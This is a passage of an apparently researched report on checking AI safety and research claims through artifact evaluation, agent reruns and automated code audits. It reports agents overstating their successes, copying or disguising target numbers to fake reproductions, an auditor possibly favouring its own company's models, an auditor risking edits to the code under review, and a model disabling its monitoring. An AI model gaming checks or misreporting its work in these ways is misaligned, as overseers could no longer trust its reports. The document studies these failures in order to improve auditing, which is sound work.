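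The share of empirical papers offering both code and public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share offering neither fell from 29% to 4%. However, a paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link to some. Nobody checked that the link worked or that the code was complete, so this is only a partial level 1 check. The gap between linking to code and providing code that runs can be large. In an older study that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers tried to run the code behind 601 computer science papers and succeeded for 48.3% of them.

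Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers whose results can be reproduced rose from 28% to 64%. They inferred this from the documentation and did not rerun any experiments. The estimate assumes that 86% of papers with both code and public data are reproducible, and 33% of papers with public data alone. For 2024, when 64% of papers had both and 27% had only data, the calculation is:

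0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64

The formula treats papers with private data as irreproducible, since they add nothing to the total. Their share fell from 32% of papers in 2014 to 9% in 2024, which accounts for part of the estimated improvement. Among papers with public data, the same method gives a smaller rise, from about 42% to 70%.

The bigger weakness is that the 86% and 33% come from only 22 papers and count partial successes. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 for which they could get the data and hardware, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 papers that shared code and data (86%) and 5 of the 15 that shared only data (33%). One paper counted as a partial success even though only one of its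 ten experiments gave a consistent result.

Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 49% to 97% for the first rate and from 15% to 58% for the second. The estimate for 2024 would be about 35% with both rates at the bottom of their intervals and about 78% with both at the top. It also assumes that rates from a few old, famous papers apply to every paper at five conferences in 2024, and Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that it is highly uncertain. Sharing clearly increased, and this probably made more research reproducible, but the 64% figure is extrapolated from small samples rather than measured on the 2024 papers.

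Checklists may not deserve much credit for the increase. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each kind of documentation was improving before and after each conference introduced its checklist or, in ICLR's case, an optional reproducibility statement. Improvement sped up in only 15 of 35 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Hardware was the exception, since the share of NeurIPS papers describing it had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year and rose by 11.7 after the checklist. Perhaps checklists work best for facts that authors know but hadn't thought to include. The comparison can't rule out other benefits, partly because sharing of public data was already so common that it had little room to speed up.

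Since 2018, papers with at least one industry author have been slightly better documented than purely academic ones. This is weak evidence about companies' safety reports, because a company can choose which research to send to a conference. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive edge.

### Trackers

For years, Papers with Code was the easiest way to find the code behind a machine learning result. The free website linked papers to their code and ranked their reported scores on public tests. By one count, it had more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. Coursera notes that the data remain public, but according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a would-be successor, nobody maintains the old rankings. Hugging Face now has a page of popular papers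 with links to their code. In June 2026 Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, announced an attempt to revive the original site. AI agents read the papers and build the rankings, and Rogge was checking the results alone.

These trackers record that code exists and that somebody reported a score. A newer proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), gets closer to the checks that safety claims need. It uses the details reported with an evaluation result to compute whether an outsider has enough information to rerun the evaluation. It also compares reports of the same result from different parties, flags differences above 5%, and lists the settings that differed. It doesn't give grades. The similarly named *EvalCards* (2025) sets out what developers should report about capability and safety tests so that others can repeat them.

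The 5% threshold is too crude for some safety results because it doesn't depend on the number of prompts. On HR-1000, a fall from 980 refusals to 940 is far too large to be chance, but the tracker would not flag it. On a test with 50 prompts and a refusal rate of about 90%, two honestly reported runs could easily differ by more than 5%. A tracker could fix this by calculating the expected variation from the number of prompts, if developers report that number.

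### What a scheme for company safety reports would need

None of the conference schemes covers a system card. EuroSys evaluates artifacts only for papers it has accepted. The Reproducibility Challenge accepts studies of papers from leading conferences and journals, so an attempt to reproduce one of OpenAI's published refusal rates would not qualify. The auditing plan from Brundage and colleagues is probably the closest to a scheme for companies, but it is only a proposal.

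Much of the EuroSys procedure could apply to AI safety claims. A company could submit an appendix that matched each main safety claim to the tests behind it, and reviewers could examine the prompts, logs and grader in confidence. Some rules would have to be stricter. Reviewers would need the actual prompts and the actual model, including versions with safeguards switched off where a claim depends on them, so ACM's exception for proprietary material could not apply. Someone other than the company should choose at least some of the claims. The reviewers and the company would need to agree before the rerun on how much the results may differ.

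Checking a few claims need not take long. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it got access to the model, about as long as EuroSys reviewers had in 2025. But SecureBio is a specialist organisation and examined only one area of risk. Assigning three volunteers to every claim in a system card would not be feasible. A workable scheme would have to focus on the claims that matter most to the release decision and use software for routine checks.

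Any badge would also have to apply to a fixed version of the model and the card. At EuroSys, authors sometimes accidentally deleted scripts or data while cleaning up their artifacts after evaluation, and only careful reviewers noticed. AI companies revise their cards after publication and update their tests, so a badge might be misleading within two months.

Voluntary participation is the hardest thing to change. At EuroSys, 44% of accepted papers never entered artifact evaluation, although their authors had little to lose by taking part. A company with an awkward result has much more to lose. Some conferences on formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, already refuse papers about tools unless the tools pass artifact evaluation. D'Elia and colleagues want evaluation to be compulsory more widely, but with exemptions for industry papers, whose authors often can't share artifacts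 for privacy or business reasons. A scheme for AI companies could not make that exemption, because it would exempt every company the scheme was meant to evaluate.

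## Can AI agents rerun experiments and confirm the results?

AI agents can already do a good part of the work that artifact reviewers do by hand. When authors release their code, the strongest agents can use it to reproduce most of the results that people can. They do much worse when they have to write the code themselves. If an agent reproduces a published number, that is fairly good evidence that the number is right, as long as somebody checks how the agent got it, but a failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the number is wrong.

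### How an agent reruns a paper

Before an agent can rerun an experiment, someone has to choose which claim to test. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark published in September. For each paper, they chose the least resource-intensive experiment that would still support the central claim. For example, the target for the paper on SharpZO, a method for adapting models that link images and text, is an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of satellite images.

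The next step is to decide how close is close enough, before anyone sees a result. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, had five people run each experiment and accepted a new result if it fell within

mean ± the larger of 2.78 × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 1% of the mean

where s is the standard deviation of the five results. The 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution, for a 95% interval based on five observations, and the square root allows for the uncertainty in their mean. The margin works out at about three standard deviations, which would be about 13 refusals on the invented test HR-1000. A result that is too good also fails, because the aim is to recover the published number.

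The agent then builds a software environment in which the code will run. This is difficult, especially with old code. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a bare cloud machine and asked them to set up 51 research artifacts. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, set up 51% of them and the worst 8%, although scripts written by people worked for all of them. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, often after testing something easier than the experiment it was supposed to prepare. Newer models would probably do better.

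Finally, the agent runs the experiment, compares the result with the target and logs what it did. In RECLAIM, it receives the paper, links to the released artifacts and the target value, but has to work out which settings produce that value. It then reports what it ran, what it changed and whether it succeeded. The logs matter because the agents' reports of success are unreliable. The agents claimed 128 successes, while the benchmark's grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had only 10 confirmed, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, with 19 claimed and 27 confirmed.

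### How often agents succeed

PaperBench (2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. Baek and Pradel report in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) that its top score is 21.0%, below the human baseline. CORE-Bench (2024) tests whether agents can rerun released code that is known to work, and recent models have largely solved it.

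RECLAIM covers the ground between these benchmarks by sorting papers according to what their authors released. Each of four agents tried every paper once.

| Tier | What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 23% |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% | 22% |
| Reimplement | No code | 33 | 15% | 10% |

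Altogether, the grader confirmed 73 of 400 attempts, or 18%. The samples are small. The 41% is 14 of 34 papers, which is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 58%. The equal tiers also give too much weight to papers without code, which are a minority at NeurIPS. If the tiers had the same proportions as the larger sample of NeurIPS papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, would have succeeded on about 30% of papers.

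The grader was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. It traced each reported number to the command that produced it and could recompute scores from saved outputs, but it didn't rerun the experiments. It gave zero to any attempt with a serious breach, such as copying a number from the paper, and found such breaches in 53 attempts. Three people also divided up all 396 attempts that got started and graded them without seeing the model's scores. The grader's F1 score against their verdicts was 0.82. If the people had also confirmed 73 attempts, about 60 would have been on both lists. So the overall success rate is probably about right, even though a fair number of individual verdicts are wrong.

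Each paper came with an allowance of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. Failed attempts used only 29% of it on average, so lack of computing power doesn't explain the failures. On the 12 papers with the largest allowance, the agents used about 6% of their time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Many made mistakes and stopped. In 63 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released artifact. Successful agents usually ran the paper's own scripts, and when they had to rebuild something, they tested it against a figure in the paper before using much computing time on it.

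In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment properly but got a number outside the tolerance. These misses slightly outnumber the confirmed successes and are harder to interpret. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues can't separate the agents' errors from ordinary variation between runs and hardware. Some of the papers may also be wrong.

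RECLAIM doesn't show the best that AI can do, because models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are considerably stronger than any it tested. Three of its four agents used open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7), and the fourth used Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini as agents because of their cost.

ReproBridge gives a better idea of what stronger models can do. Its five human reproducers, who could use coding agents, recovered 1,029 (70%) of 1,463 measurements from 36 papers at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Of the rest, they got a different number for 183, were blocked by missing files or faulty code on 186, and lacked the computing power or access needed for 65. Agents then attempted only the 1,029 measurements that the humans had recovered. Working from the papers' original code, Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced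 67.6% of them and Claude Opus 5 reproduced 89.2%.

Wang and colleagues had already removed every result that people couldn't reproduce, so these rates estimate how often an agent succeeds when success is possible. A checker needs that estimate to interpret a failure, but the rates are not comparable with RECLAIM's.

Better artifacts also helped a lot. When another agent had first repaired the code, fixed the environment and written launch scripts and a guide, all four models tested succeeded on more than 90% of the measurements. Preparing a paper this way cost about $140 in model fees. A company could do the same for the tests behind its main safety claims, for much less than the tests cost to run.

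### Right numbers obtained the wrong way

An agent that knows the published number can produce a match without reproducing the result. In one ReproBridge case, an agent timed part of a training run at 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, its own projection for the full dataset, even though the measured time would have passed. In the first round of tests on the original code, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the published value on 869 measurements, but an auditor built on OpenAI's Codex rejected 173 of those matches because of how the agent had obtained them.

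To test the auditors, two people checked 818 results by hand and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had caught 31 of these and a Claude auditor 24, and each had wrongly flagged four valid results. More worryingly, the Claude auditor rejected far fewer results than Codex did when the model under test was also a Claude model. On Gemini's matches from the original code, the Claude auditor rejected 119 and Codex 173. On matches from three Claude models, the Claude auditor rejected 45 and Codex 157, and for Opus 5 it rejected none while Codex rejected 43. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the Claude models may have committed subtler violations. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a company's own model to audit that company's claims.

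Baek and Pradel took more precautions with Artisan, an agent that reproduces tables from software engineering papers. During development, they saw an agent disguise the expected table by encoding it, then decode it and present it as output. Artisan therefore sees the table with the digits hidden, and it has to produce a script that anyone can run later without the agent. A fixed program compares the script's output with the paper, and a language model then judges whether the script generated the results or just copied them. When Baek and Pradel removed the language model check, 21 of 60 final scripts merely copied stored results, compared with 2 when it was in place.

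Artisan reproduced 44 of the 60 tables using GPT-5.1, at an average cost of $0.45 each. Baek and Pradel had already confirmed by hand that all 60 could be reproduced, so this is again a success rate on reproducible results only. For 20 of the 44, the script started from raw data that the authors had saved, which confirms the analysis (level 2 on the five-level scale) but not that a new experiment would give the same data (level 3).

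The work also found 20 mismatches between papers and their artifacts, in 13 of the 23 papers studied. Four were only rounding errors, but authors confirmed 14 of the other 16. All of these papers had earned a Reusable badge, which doesn't require reviewers to reproduce the results.

### Two thousand papers in 19 days

The largest trial of this kind, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. It invited anyone with a coding agent to pick a paper from the conference, try to reproduce its claims and publish a logbook of the experiments, simplifications and failures. An automated judge checked the logbooks. According to the organisers' report, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 2,226 papers.

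| Outcome | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 11% (242 papers) |

A paper can appear in more than one row. The participants' agents examined 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper, so a paper in the top row may have 15 claims that nobody confirmed. Checking more claims per paper also makes a false alarm more likely. If agents wrongly rejected 1% of sound claims, a flawless paper with 16 claims would have a 15% chance of at least one rejection. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of papers that contain an error.

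The organisers told the judge not to trust the agents' assessments of their own work, and they rechecked every claimed falsification themselves. They withdrew one after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units, as Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) recount in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. If a similar mistake led to a public accusation about a company's safety claim, it could do real damage before anyone corrected it.

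The conflicting results are perhaps the most useful finding, because an audit that relied on one agent's verdict would miss them. Participants produced about three logbooks per paper on average. If some papers had only one team, the rate of conflict among the others was higher than 11%. Money probably limited what the teams could try. The first 750 participants each received $20 in computing credit, enough for about ten hours on an H100 at the price used in RECLAIM. Hugging Face had allocated all the credit by the third day.

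### Agents in conference reviewing

Dong and colleagues used agents in a more controlled setting, to check accepted papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference before publication. Authors first filled in a checklist for each figure and table, stating which command produced it, how long that took and how much of the result an outsider could reproduce. One agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each item, and another reviewed its findings. Human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors. Unresolved problems kept a paper out of the proceedings.

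The agents examined 133 figures and tables from 36 papers. They recorded separately whether the code ran and whether the authors needed to do anything:

| | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code ran and gave output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Code did not run successfully | 17 | 68 | 85 |

In 80% of the failed checks, there was no reason to contact the authors, often because the full experiment would have taken too long or the authors had already explained that they couldn't share some of the data. But three successful runs revealed problems, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. Another experiment would have taken five hours, well over the limit, but the agent could see without running it that the core code was missing.

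After human review, the conference raised 20 issues with ten author teams. Fourteen were about missing code, including nine in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and reviewers eventually closed every issue, though not always because the result had been reproduced. In six cases, the agent recommended closing the issue once the missing code had arrived, although full reproduction was still impractical. In another, a reviewer found that code the agent had reported missing was elsewhere in the repository.

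The checklist can also lead agents to miss problems. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank form. With the answers, the agent asked for action on 58% of items, compared with 72% without them. Much of that difference is presumably useful, since the authors had explained real limitations. But in one paper the checklist directed agents to a table of saved results, and all three agents that read the checklist went no further than the table. An agent with a blank form traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found a threshold that differed from the one in the paper. If a company tells an auditor which script to run, the auditor may miss a problem in an earlier step, so it would be sensible to run some audits without the company's instructions.

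The audits weren't fully consistent, even when the agent had the same information. In the three repeats with completed checklists, it marked 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 items as needing action.

The MLSys conference also used an agent in 2026, and authors could respond to its findings or fix their code before it checked again. For some papers, the agent read training logs that the authors supplied instead of repeating the full training. This shortcut is reasonable, but the check then depends on the authors supplying genuine logs.

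ArtifactCopilot, the agent proposed in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, recommends badges for research artifacts. On 60 artifacts, it chose the same badge level as human reviewers 71% of the time. When it judged an artifact good enough for the Functional badge, the humans agreed in nearly 99% of cases, but it missed 29% of the artifacts that deserved one. Three runs on the same artifact gave the same badge for only 32 of the 60. At about $0.13 per run, it would be cheap enough to run several times on each artifact, with people checking those on which the runs disagree. Human reviewers aren't a perfect standard either. While developing the scoring rules, two of the agent's designers independently agreed on the badge for only 54% of a trial set, and had to clarify the rules to agree on the rest.

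### What a success or a failure is worth

How much a rerun should change a reader's mind depends mostly on how often the agent succeeds with sound results. Suppose that 80% of a set of published results are sound and that the agent wrongly confirms 5% of the unsound ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a result is sound after one attempt:

| Share of sound results the agent confirms | Chance that a result is sound after a success | Chance that a result is sound after a failure |
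|---|---|---|
| 41% | 97% | 71% |
| 89% | 99% | 32% |

The 41% is the best rate in RECLAIM, which somewhat understates the agent's ability because some of those papers may be unsound. The 89% is Opus 5's rate in ReproBridge. A failure by the weaker agent only lowers the chance that the result is sound from 80% to 71%, while a failure by the stronger one makes the result more likely wrong than right. Better agents therefore make failures much more informative, but successes are informative even with weak agents.

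The checker can usually learn from the logs why a rerun failed, which the table doesn't take into account. If the software wouldn't install, the checker has learned something about the artifact but almost nothing about the claim. If the agent ran the right experiment several times and kept getting the same number, and it doesn't match the paper's, the result is in serious doubt.

A rerun can fail because of a fault in the released code, even when the published result is correct. For one ReproBridge paper, the authors' data loader silently gave all 10,000 test images the same label. An agent using it measured an error score of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With correctly labelled images, the agent got 2.288, close to the published figure.

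A successful rerun is also limited evidence. The 5% is an assumption, and it would be too low for an agent that copies results and has no effective auditor. A rerun can also repeat a mistake in the original experiment, such as a bug in the grader. Agents that mainly read the code are more likely to catch that kind of error.

### The cost of checking frontier models

None of these benchmarks shows how well agents would check claims about the leading companies' models. RECLAIM and Artisan's benchmark both exclude papers whose experiments need a paid or closed model. ReproBridge dropped four papers because they needed closed models and four more because they needed too much computing power. These exclusions are sensible for a benchmark, but they would rule out almost every claim in an OpenAI or Anthropic system card.

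Safety tests may be easier to rerun than most of the experiments in RECLAIM, because the model already exists. An agent with the right access could cheaply send the 1,000 prompts in HR-1000 to a model and grade the replies. Tests of agents cost more. OpenAI's comparison of misbehaviour used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, so even at $1 per task, one pass would cost more than $54,000.

Claims about the effects of training are much more expensive to check. A developer might say that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data made its model safer. A full test would require training the model again with and without the filter. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million H100-hours. That is more than 70,000 times the largest allowance in RECLAIM, and at RECLAIM's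 price of $2 an hour it would cost about $14 million. Outside auditors are unlikely to do this routinely, however good their agents are. They could repeat the experiment on a much smaller model, but the effect might not be the same at full size.

For expensive tests of a finished model, an auditor can rerun a random sample. If monitors flagged 10% of the 54,000 coding tasks, 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would usually give an estimate within two percentage points of that, for about a fiftieth of the cost. The auditor has to choose the sample, since a company could otherwise pick the tasks on which its model behaves best. Sampling works badly for rare events, including some of the most serious ones. If a model tries to disable its monitoring once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no attempts.

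## Can an automated reader tell whether the code supports the paper?

Rerunning an experiment shows whether the code produces the published number, but not whether the code does what the paper describes. Checking that requires reading the paper and the code side by side, which language models can now do cheaply. The better tools are usually right when they report a mismatch, but they often miss half or more of the mismatches, so an audit that finds none is weak evidence that the code supports the paper.

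In the invented test HR-1000, suppose the developer writes that the grader reads each reply in full, but the code gives it only the first 200 characters. A reply that opens with a refusal and then helps would count as a refusal, and anyone who reran the released code would still get 98%. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, found similar mismatches in research that AI agents had carried out and written up. They checked 96 repositories and reproduced the reported results for 33, but in eight of those 33 the code contradicted the written claims.

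### How a claim-to-code audit works

An audit starts with a list of claims. ReAgent, a tool built by Shen and colleagues, records each claim's dataset, metric, settings, reported result and place in the document. Chen, Zhao and colleagues use a more mechanical method in *FABSCORE*, counting every figure label and every number in a results table or results section as a separate claim. This gave them 6,978 claims from 144 papers, or about 48 per paper.

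The auditor then looks for the code behind each claim. ReAgent starts with the README, the configuration files and the scripts that launch the experiments, and works from there to the relevant functions. To check the claim about full replies in HR-1000, it would have to find the function that prepares each reply for the grader.

The automated reader then compares the code with the paper. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) distinguishes three ways they can conflict. The code may do something different from the method in the paper, as when the grader sees only 200 characters. A step in the paper may be missing from the code. Or the code may include an important step that the paper leaves out, such as dropping the prompts on which a model timed out. Ordinary bugs don't count, nor do default settings that a user can change to match the paper. If reading doesn't settle whether the code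 and paper conflict, some tools also run the relevant code.

Finally, a second pass challenges the findings before a person sees them. AuditOwl (Iversen and colleagues) uses an independent adversarial pass for this. Its findings cite specific places in the paper and code, and for about half of them the agent also writes a small program to test the finding. A reviewer can then quickly confirm or reject a finding without learning an unfamiliar codebase.

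An audit from a 2025 conference for AI-authored papers shows why findings need challenging. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), the coding agent Claude Code rated one submission as high risk. It had some good reasons, such as the lack of result files and of code to calculate the paper's statistics. But it also listed as a critical problem that the code called for models named GPT-5 and o3, which it said did not exist. Both existed, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested GPT-5 themselves. The audit dates from October 2025, but the agent checked the names against what it believed OpenAI offered in January, presumably because its training data stopped around then. In a safety audit, the model under test will often be newer than the auditor's training data, so this mistake could easily recur. Access to an up-to-date list of models would prevent it.

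### A hundred papers from NeurIPS 2025

Iversen and colleagues ran AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the main track of NeurIPS 2025. It could retrieve code for 87 of them. It flagged 609 discrepancies in those 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity. Most concerned incomplete code or a mismatch between the paper and the code, but the agent also found technical bugs and serious problems with the methods.

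AuditOwl found the code behind every traced result for only 8% of the papers. A paper with 20 results fails this test if the script for one of them is missing, and the agent may have overlooked some code that was there. Still, an outsider trying to trace every number in a typical NeurIPS paper back to its source (level 2 on the five-level scale) would get stuck somewhere.

Eleven machine learning researchers then evaluated 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two findings incorrect (1.7%) and ten others trivial. With a sample of this size, the true share of incorrect findings could be from about 0.5% to 6%, and even 6% would be very good. Few human reviewers could raise seven problems per paper and be wrong so rarely.

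These figures measure precision but leave recall unknown, because nobody searched the 87 codebases for discrepancies that AuditOwl had missed. If it found half of all the discrepancies, it missed roughly 600. The adversarial pass probably lowers recall somewhat by rejecting some true findings that are hard to prove. This trade-off is sensible when the aim is to help busy reviewers, but less so for a safety claim, where a missed fault may matter much more than an hour spent on a false alarm.

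### How much the auditors miss

To measure recall, a researcher needs a list of faults that doesn't come from the auditor. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real conflicts between papers and code from complaints on GitHub and from published reproduction studies. They gave 22 models the papers and the code. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the conflicts.

Steps that the paper left out were the hardest to catch. The auditor knows what to look for in the code when the paper mentions a step, but otherwise has to decide which of the code's many undocumented details are important enough to report. Leaving something out is also one of the easiest ways to make a safety result look better than it is. Recall also fell as the code got longer, and most models did worst on the most recent papers, which they were least likely to have seen in training. A company's new,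 unpublished evaluation harness would be difficult for both reasons.

All of these models are now well behind the best, and each read the paper and code in one long prompt instead of exploring the files as an agent would. Current agents would probably find more. But the tests may also overstate recall. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych pooled the known conflicts with all the valid ones found by any of three models, for a total of 129. GPT-5 found 51% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro 41%. The pool leaves out any conflict that everyone missed, so true recall must be at or below these figures.

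The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the recall of FabScore, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, although they didn't try to measure recall. They ran one version on Claude Code and another on OpenAI's Codex, and had experts check the flags on the same 30 papers. The experts confirmed 142 of the 144 claims that the Claude version flagged, a precision of 98.6%, and 270 of the 337 that the Codex version flagged. If both versions counted claims in the same way, the papers contained at least 270 bad claims, and the Claude version found no more than 53% of them. Chen and colleagues chose the Claude version for their main study because of its precision. For a safety audit, I would lean towards the Codex version, because it found 128 more confirmed problems, although it also raised 65 more false alarms.

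*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, based on 7,553 problems that people reported on GitHub while trying to use the code from 1,149 machine learning papers. Its agents read the code without running it. On papers from ICLR 2026, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, cost $1.26 per run and raised something related to at least one reported problem for 90% of the papers, but it identified only 25% of the individual problems exactly. It was better at spotting missing files and mismatched settings than at spotting code that runs normally but gives a wrong number. That kind of error is particularly worrying in a safety test, because there is no crash to give anyone a reason to look for it.

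Li and colleagues also report a 3.5% false-positive rate for this agent, but it covers only cases in which the agent raised a problem that the authors had already fixed. It excludes all other false alarms, so it isn't comparable with the false-positive rates in other studies.

High recall is easy if false alarms don't matter. Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with two other auditors on their 96 repositories, 28 of which had at least one conflict that a careful reader could find without running the code. All three auditors used GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

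| Auditor | Flagged, of 28 faulty repositories | Flagged, of 68 sound repositories | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 31% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 42% |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 78% |

Static-Audit, which was adapted from a tool for a somewhat different task, had perfect recall because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. ReAgent flagged only 39 and caught seven of the eight repositories whose numbers had reproduced although the code contradicted the claims, but 16 of its flags were wrong. An auditor that passed every repository would have been correct 71% of the time, so an accuracy figure means little by itself. The comparison excludes another 92 repositories that lacked the code, data or report needed for an audit, and every repository came from a single research system.

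### Interpretability research

The study closest to AI safety research is by Bai and colleagues. Their auditor, MechEvalAgent, checked 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts, such as a small group of components that together perform a task. A developer might use such research to argue that a model lacks a particular hidden tendency, so it matters whether the experiments are sound.

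MechEvalAgent goes further than most of these tools. It compares the researchers' original plan with the code, which can reveal that they quietly replaced the planned method with one that gave better results. It also repeats the experiments, then tests the findings on a new model or new data to see whether they generalise. In one project, a research agent had reported a score of 0.66 for how well its explanation matched the model's behaviour, but all three of the auditor's replications gave 0.72 because the agent had calculated the score on only some of the examples. The correct score was more favourable, but the evaluation was still faulty. In another project, the code meant to validate the examples checked only whether they appeared on a list, not whether they were valid for the task.

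More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. These rates don't tell us much about published interpretability research, since people wrote only 10 of the 30 projects. AI agents produced the other 20, half of which repeated established findings and half of which explored open questions. The agreement of more than 80% with human experts is also a little less impressive than it sounds. Checks on consistency failed 27% of the time, so two raters who each marked that share as failures at random would agree on about 60% of them. Only one expert assessed each project, so we can't know how often two experts would have agreed.

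During development, Bai and colleagues found a risk that the auditor would modify the source files it was checking. They restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. Anyone who gives an agent access to a company's evaluation code should do the same, and keep an untouched copy of the code.

Some methodological flaws can be detected from the paper alone. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that detects seven common pitfalls in computer security research with an F1 score above 92%. The result is promising, but it is based on only 30 labelled papers.

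### Testing an auditor on programs with known faults

None of these studies has a complete list of the faults in its sample. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the independent researcher Zhaohe Dong (2026) avoided this problem by using short programs and identifying the faulty ones with tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 small programming problems and could see only some of the tests for each problem. Dong counted a solution as defective if it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. This gave 110 defective programs, about 10% of all the solutions, which Dong compared with 150 correct ones.

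The auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from a different company. It read each program eight times without seeing the hidden tests. A program counted as flagged if, in any of the eight readings, the auditor found a fault serious enough to block it. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs on average. Eight readings caught 30.0% (95% interval 20% to 41%), but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points of recall, so more readings would have caught more defective programs, but they would also have flagged more correct ones. When Dong pooled 20 readings from three auditors, recall rose to 48% and the false-positive rate to 36%.

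Suppose a company has 1,000 such programs, of which 10% are defective. With eight readings, the auditor flags 30 of the 100 defective programs and 144 of the 900 correct ones, so someone has to look through 174 programs to find the 30 defective ones. Of the 826 programs that pass, 70 are still defective, so passing the audit lowers the chance that a program is defective only from 10% to 8.5%.

These rates come from very short programs that had already passed a set of visible tests, so the easiest faults were gone before the auditor started. The auditor would presumably catch a larger share of all the mistakes a model makes. But real evaluation harnesses are much longer, and length made the auditors in SciCoQA worse. The 8.5% is best taken as an example of how little a pass can mean, not as a forecast for any particular company.

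Dong repeated the experiment on code for scientific problems, with tests written by scientists. The auditor did much better on these programs, which had not been through any visible tests first. The table applies the rates from both experiments to 1,000 programs with 100 defects.

| Programs and readings | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Unflagged programs still defective |
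|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, eight readings | 174 | 30 | 17% | 8.5% |
| Scientific code, one reading | 240 | 62 | 26% | 5.0% |
| Scientific code, eight readings | 397 | 73 | 18% | 4.5% |

For the scientific code, the seven extra readings find 11 more defects and produce 157 more flags. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed defect would be, but one reading looks like the better choice for most purposes.

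The precision in this table is far below AuditOwl's 98%, partly because discrepancies are very common in research code and AuditOwl had plenty of real ones to find. Another reason is that AuditOwl's evaluators judged whether each finding was true, while Dong checked whether the program failed a test. A valid criticism of a program that passes all its tests would count as correct in the AuditOwl evaluation but as a false positive in Dong's.

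Some of the missed defects may not have been the auditors' fault. Three auditors all missed the same 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two models reviewed those 57 and agreed that in 44 cases the problem description didn't specify what the hidden tests required, though no human checked these judgements. Similarly, if a developer never defines "refuses", an auditor can't tell whether the grader is right to count a reply that refuses half of a request as a refusal.

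### Small changes to an auditor

The results depended heavily on how Dong set up the audit. Adding a one-sentence instruction to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of defective programs the auditor flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The instruction may also have caused more false alarms, although the increase was small enough to be chance.

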